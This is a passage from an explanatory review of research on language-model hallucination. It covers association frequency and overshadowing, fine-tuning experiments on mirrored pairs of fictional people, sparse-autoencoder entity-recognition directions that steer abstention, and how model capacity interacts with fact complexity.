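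Larger models were more prone to overshadowing, which conflicts with most other research. Smith and colleagues, for example, found that larger models recalled academic references much better. R counts only the errors in which a model gives the common answer, so a larger model may make fewer errors overall but more of this kind.

### Mirrored pairs of invented people

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats the relative frequency of two competing associations as the starting odds between their answers. Its main theorem assumes that the wording of the question doesn't change those odds, so a model should favour whichever answer has the more common association. For example, a model asked whether Albert Einstein or Enrico Fermi did not formulate special relativity may choose Einstein despite the word "not", because text about special relativity mentions him so often.

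This argument depends mostly on the assumption that a question's wording doesn't help the model. If that were always true, a model would get nearly every such question wrong whenever the wrong association was more common. The researchers tested GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models on 2,925 questions of this type about pairs of scientists, and the error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23%. Even the worst model answered most questions correctly, so for most questions either the wrong association was not the stronger one or the wording did help. Lack of knowledge can't explain many of the errors, because the model gave the relevant facts correctly when asked about them separately.

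The same problem can affect everyday reasoning. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, presumably because text about short distances usually does, even though the car has to be there to be washed. On 500 questions with similarly tempting wrong answers, Gemini made mistakes on 3.6% and DeepSeek on 36.4%.

None of these tests changed how often an association appeared in training. *When the Wrong Key Wins* did so in September 2026, using 50 pairs of fictional people. The two people in each pair shared four facts and differed in a fifth. The experiment gave one person extra exposure to one of the shared facts and reversed the assignment for the other person. This reversal prevents a memorable name from producing the effect.

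They then asked the model questions that pointed towards one person or the other, and measured how much its preference between the two names depended on which of the competing facts the question mentioned. The dose in the table runs from 0, for no difference in exposure, to 1, for the largest difference. Each value is an average over three training runs.

| Model | Dose 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Dose 1 |
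|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.028 | 0.055 | 0.131 | 0.200 | 0.232 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.002 | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Ministral-3 | 0.013 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.285 | 0.564 |

The values are differences in average log probability per token. At the highest dose, the competing facts changed the ratio between the names' probabilities by a factor of 1.76 per token (exp(0.564)) in Ministral-3, but only 1.07 in Llama-3.2. In all three models, extra exposure to a fact increased the relative probability of the associated person's name.

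This is good evidence that relative frequency affects a model's preferences, because both people shared the same facts. It is weaker evidence about hallucination, because a change in preference produces a wrong answer only if it is large enough to reverse the model's choice, which would rarely happen in Llama-3.2.

The experiment also used continued training instead of pretraining, and changed only the last four layers of models that could already recall facts. The same number of exposures may have quite a different effect in pretraining, given the plateau and the forgetting that Zucchet and colleagues found.

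### Internal signals of known and unknown names

A model that lacks a fact hallucinates only if it answers anyway. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for internal signals that influence whether a model answers, using Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got them all wrong.

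They found the signals with sparse autoencoders, networks that break down a model's internal vector into a sum of a few directions from a large set. Across all four types, some directions were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one direction responded to "Michael Joordan" and the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine", and another to Michael Jordan and "Yellow Submarine".

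Ferrando and colleagues then changed the signals by adding a multiple of a direction to the model's internal vector:

new vector = old vector + strength × direction

Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the post-trained version of Gemma 2 2B decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and preventing the model from using that direction greatly reduced the number it declined. Strengthening the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, but it could still cause a hallucination. For example, the unmodified model declined a question about Wilson Brown, an invented basketball player, but it made up an answer when the "known" direction was strengthened. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the model decline a question about a famous player.

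These changes show that the signals affect abstention. But the changes were drastic, with added vectors about twice as long as the model's own internal vectors, and the effects were weaker in the larger models. The signals also affected recall. Strengthening the "unknown" direction reduced attention to the entity's name in the parts of the model that retrieve facts, even when the entity was well known.

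Ferrando and colleagues found the directions in the base model, before any training to decline questions, so post-training seems to use an existing signal. The model's own reports about what it knew were less reliable. When asked whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, Gemma 2 2B still favored "yes".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic describe a related mechanism in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and signals for known entities suppress that default. *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a forum post, reports a small follow-up. Strengthening signals associated with Michael Jordan when Gemma read about an invented person, Michael Batkin, raised the probability of "basketball" from 3.4% to 12.5% and made it the most likely next word. This does not isolate the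 effect of recognition, because those signals may also carry information about basketball.

If recognising a name makes a model less likely to abstain, the riskiest subject may be one with a familiar name and few known facts, such as a footballer who appears in thousands of match reports but whose birthplace is on only one page. This could help explain the near-certain errors that Huang and colleagues found on moderately popular subjects.

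The steering experiments do not test this case, because Ferrando and colleagues discarded entities that fell between known and unknown. They also classified entities by the models' answers rather than by how often a corpus mentions them. A researcher could test the case directly by training a model on invented biographies that mention some people thousands of times and others only a few times, but never give anyone's birthplace. The researcher could then compare how often the model invents birthplaces for each group.

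### Complexity at fixed frequency

No comparable experiment appears to have varied the complexity of a subject, held its frequency fixed and measured hallucination. Allen-Zhu and Li came closest. They kept exposure at 1,000 times per fact and varied the number of attributes per person, the length of the values and the number of possible values. The models could store about 2 bits per parameter in every setting.

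A model with a fixed capacity in bits can store fewer complex facts than simple ones. Specifying one of 10 values takes 3.3 bits, and specifying one of 10,000 takes 13.3. Ignoring the space needed for the names and the list of values, a model with a million parameters could store about 600,000 of the simpler facts or 150,000 of the more complex ones. But when the training data contained less than about 1.8 bits per parameter, the models learned nearly everything. Complexity might therefore increase errors only when a model is short of capacity, as may happen with the long tail of a real corpus.

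Zhang, Li and colleagues also measured hallucination while keeping P fixed and lengthening the shared part of the prompt, up to 100 times the length of the distinguishing part. R again rose with the logarithm of the length ratio. The same seemed to happen when they asked GPT-4o about a dead cat in Schrödinger's box. It correctly answered that the chance of finding the cat alive was 0% when the question was short, but answered 50% when they described the experiment at greater length. The added complexity is in the question, though, since the cat is dead in both versions.

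A researcher could test the effect of a subject's complexity by training one model on invented people, some with, for example, five attributes and others with 50, and showing it every fact equally often. The researcher would then ask for the same few attributes about everyone and count the false answers. Repeating this with models of several sizes would show whether any effect of complexity disappears when the model has spare capacity.
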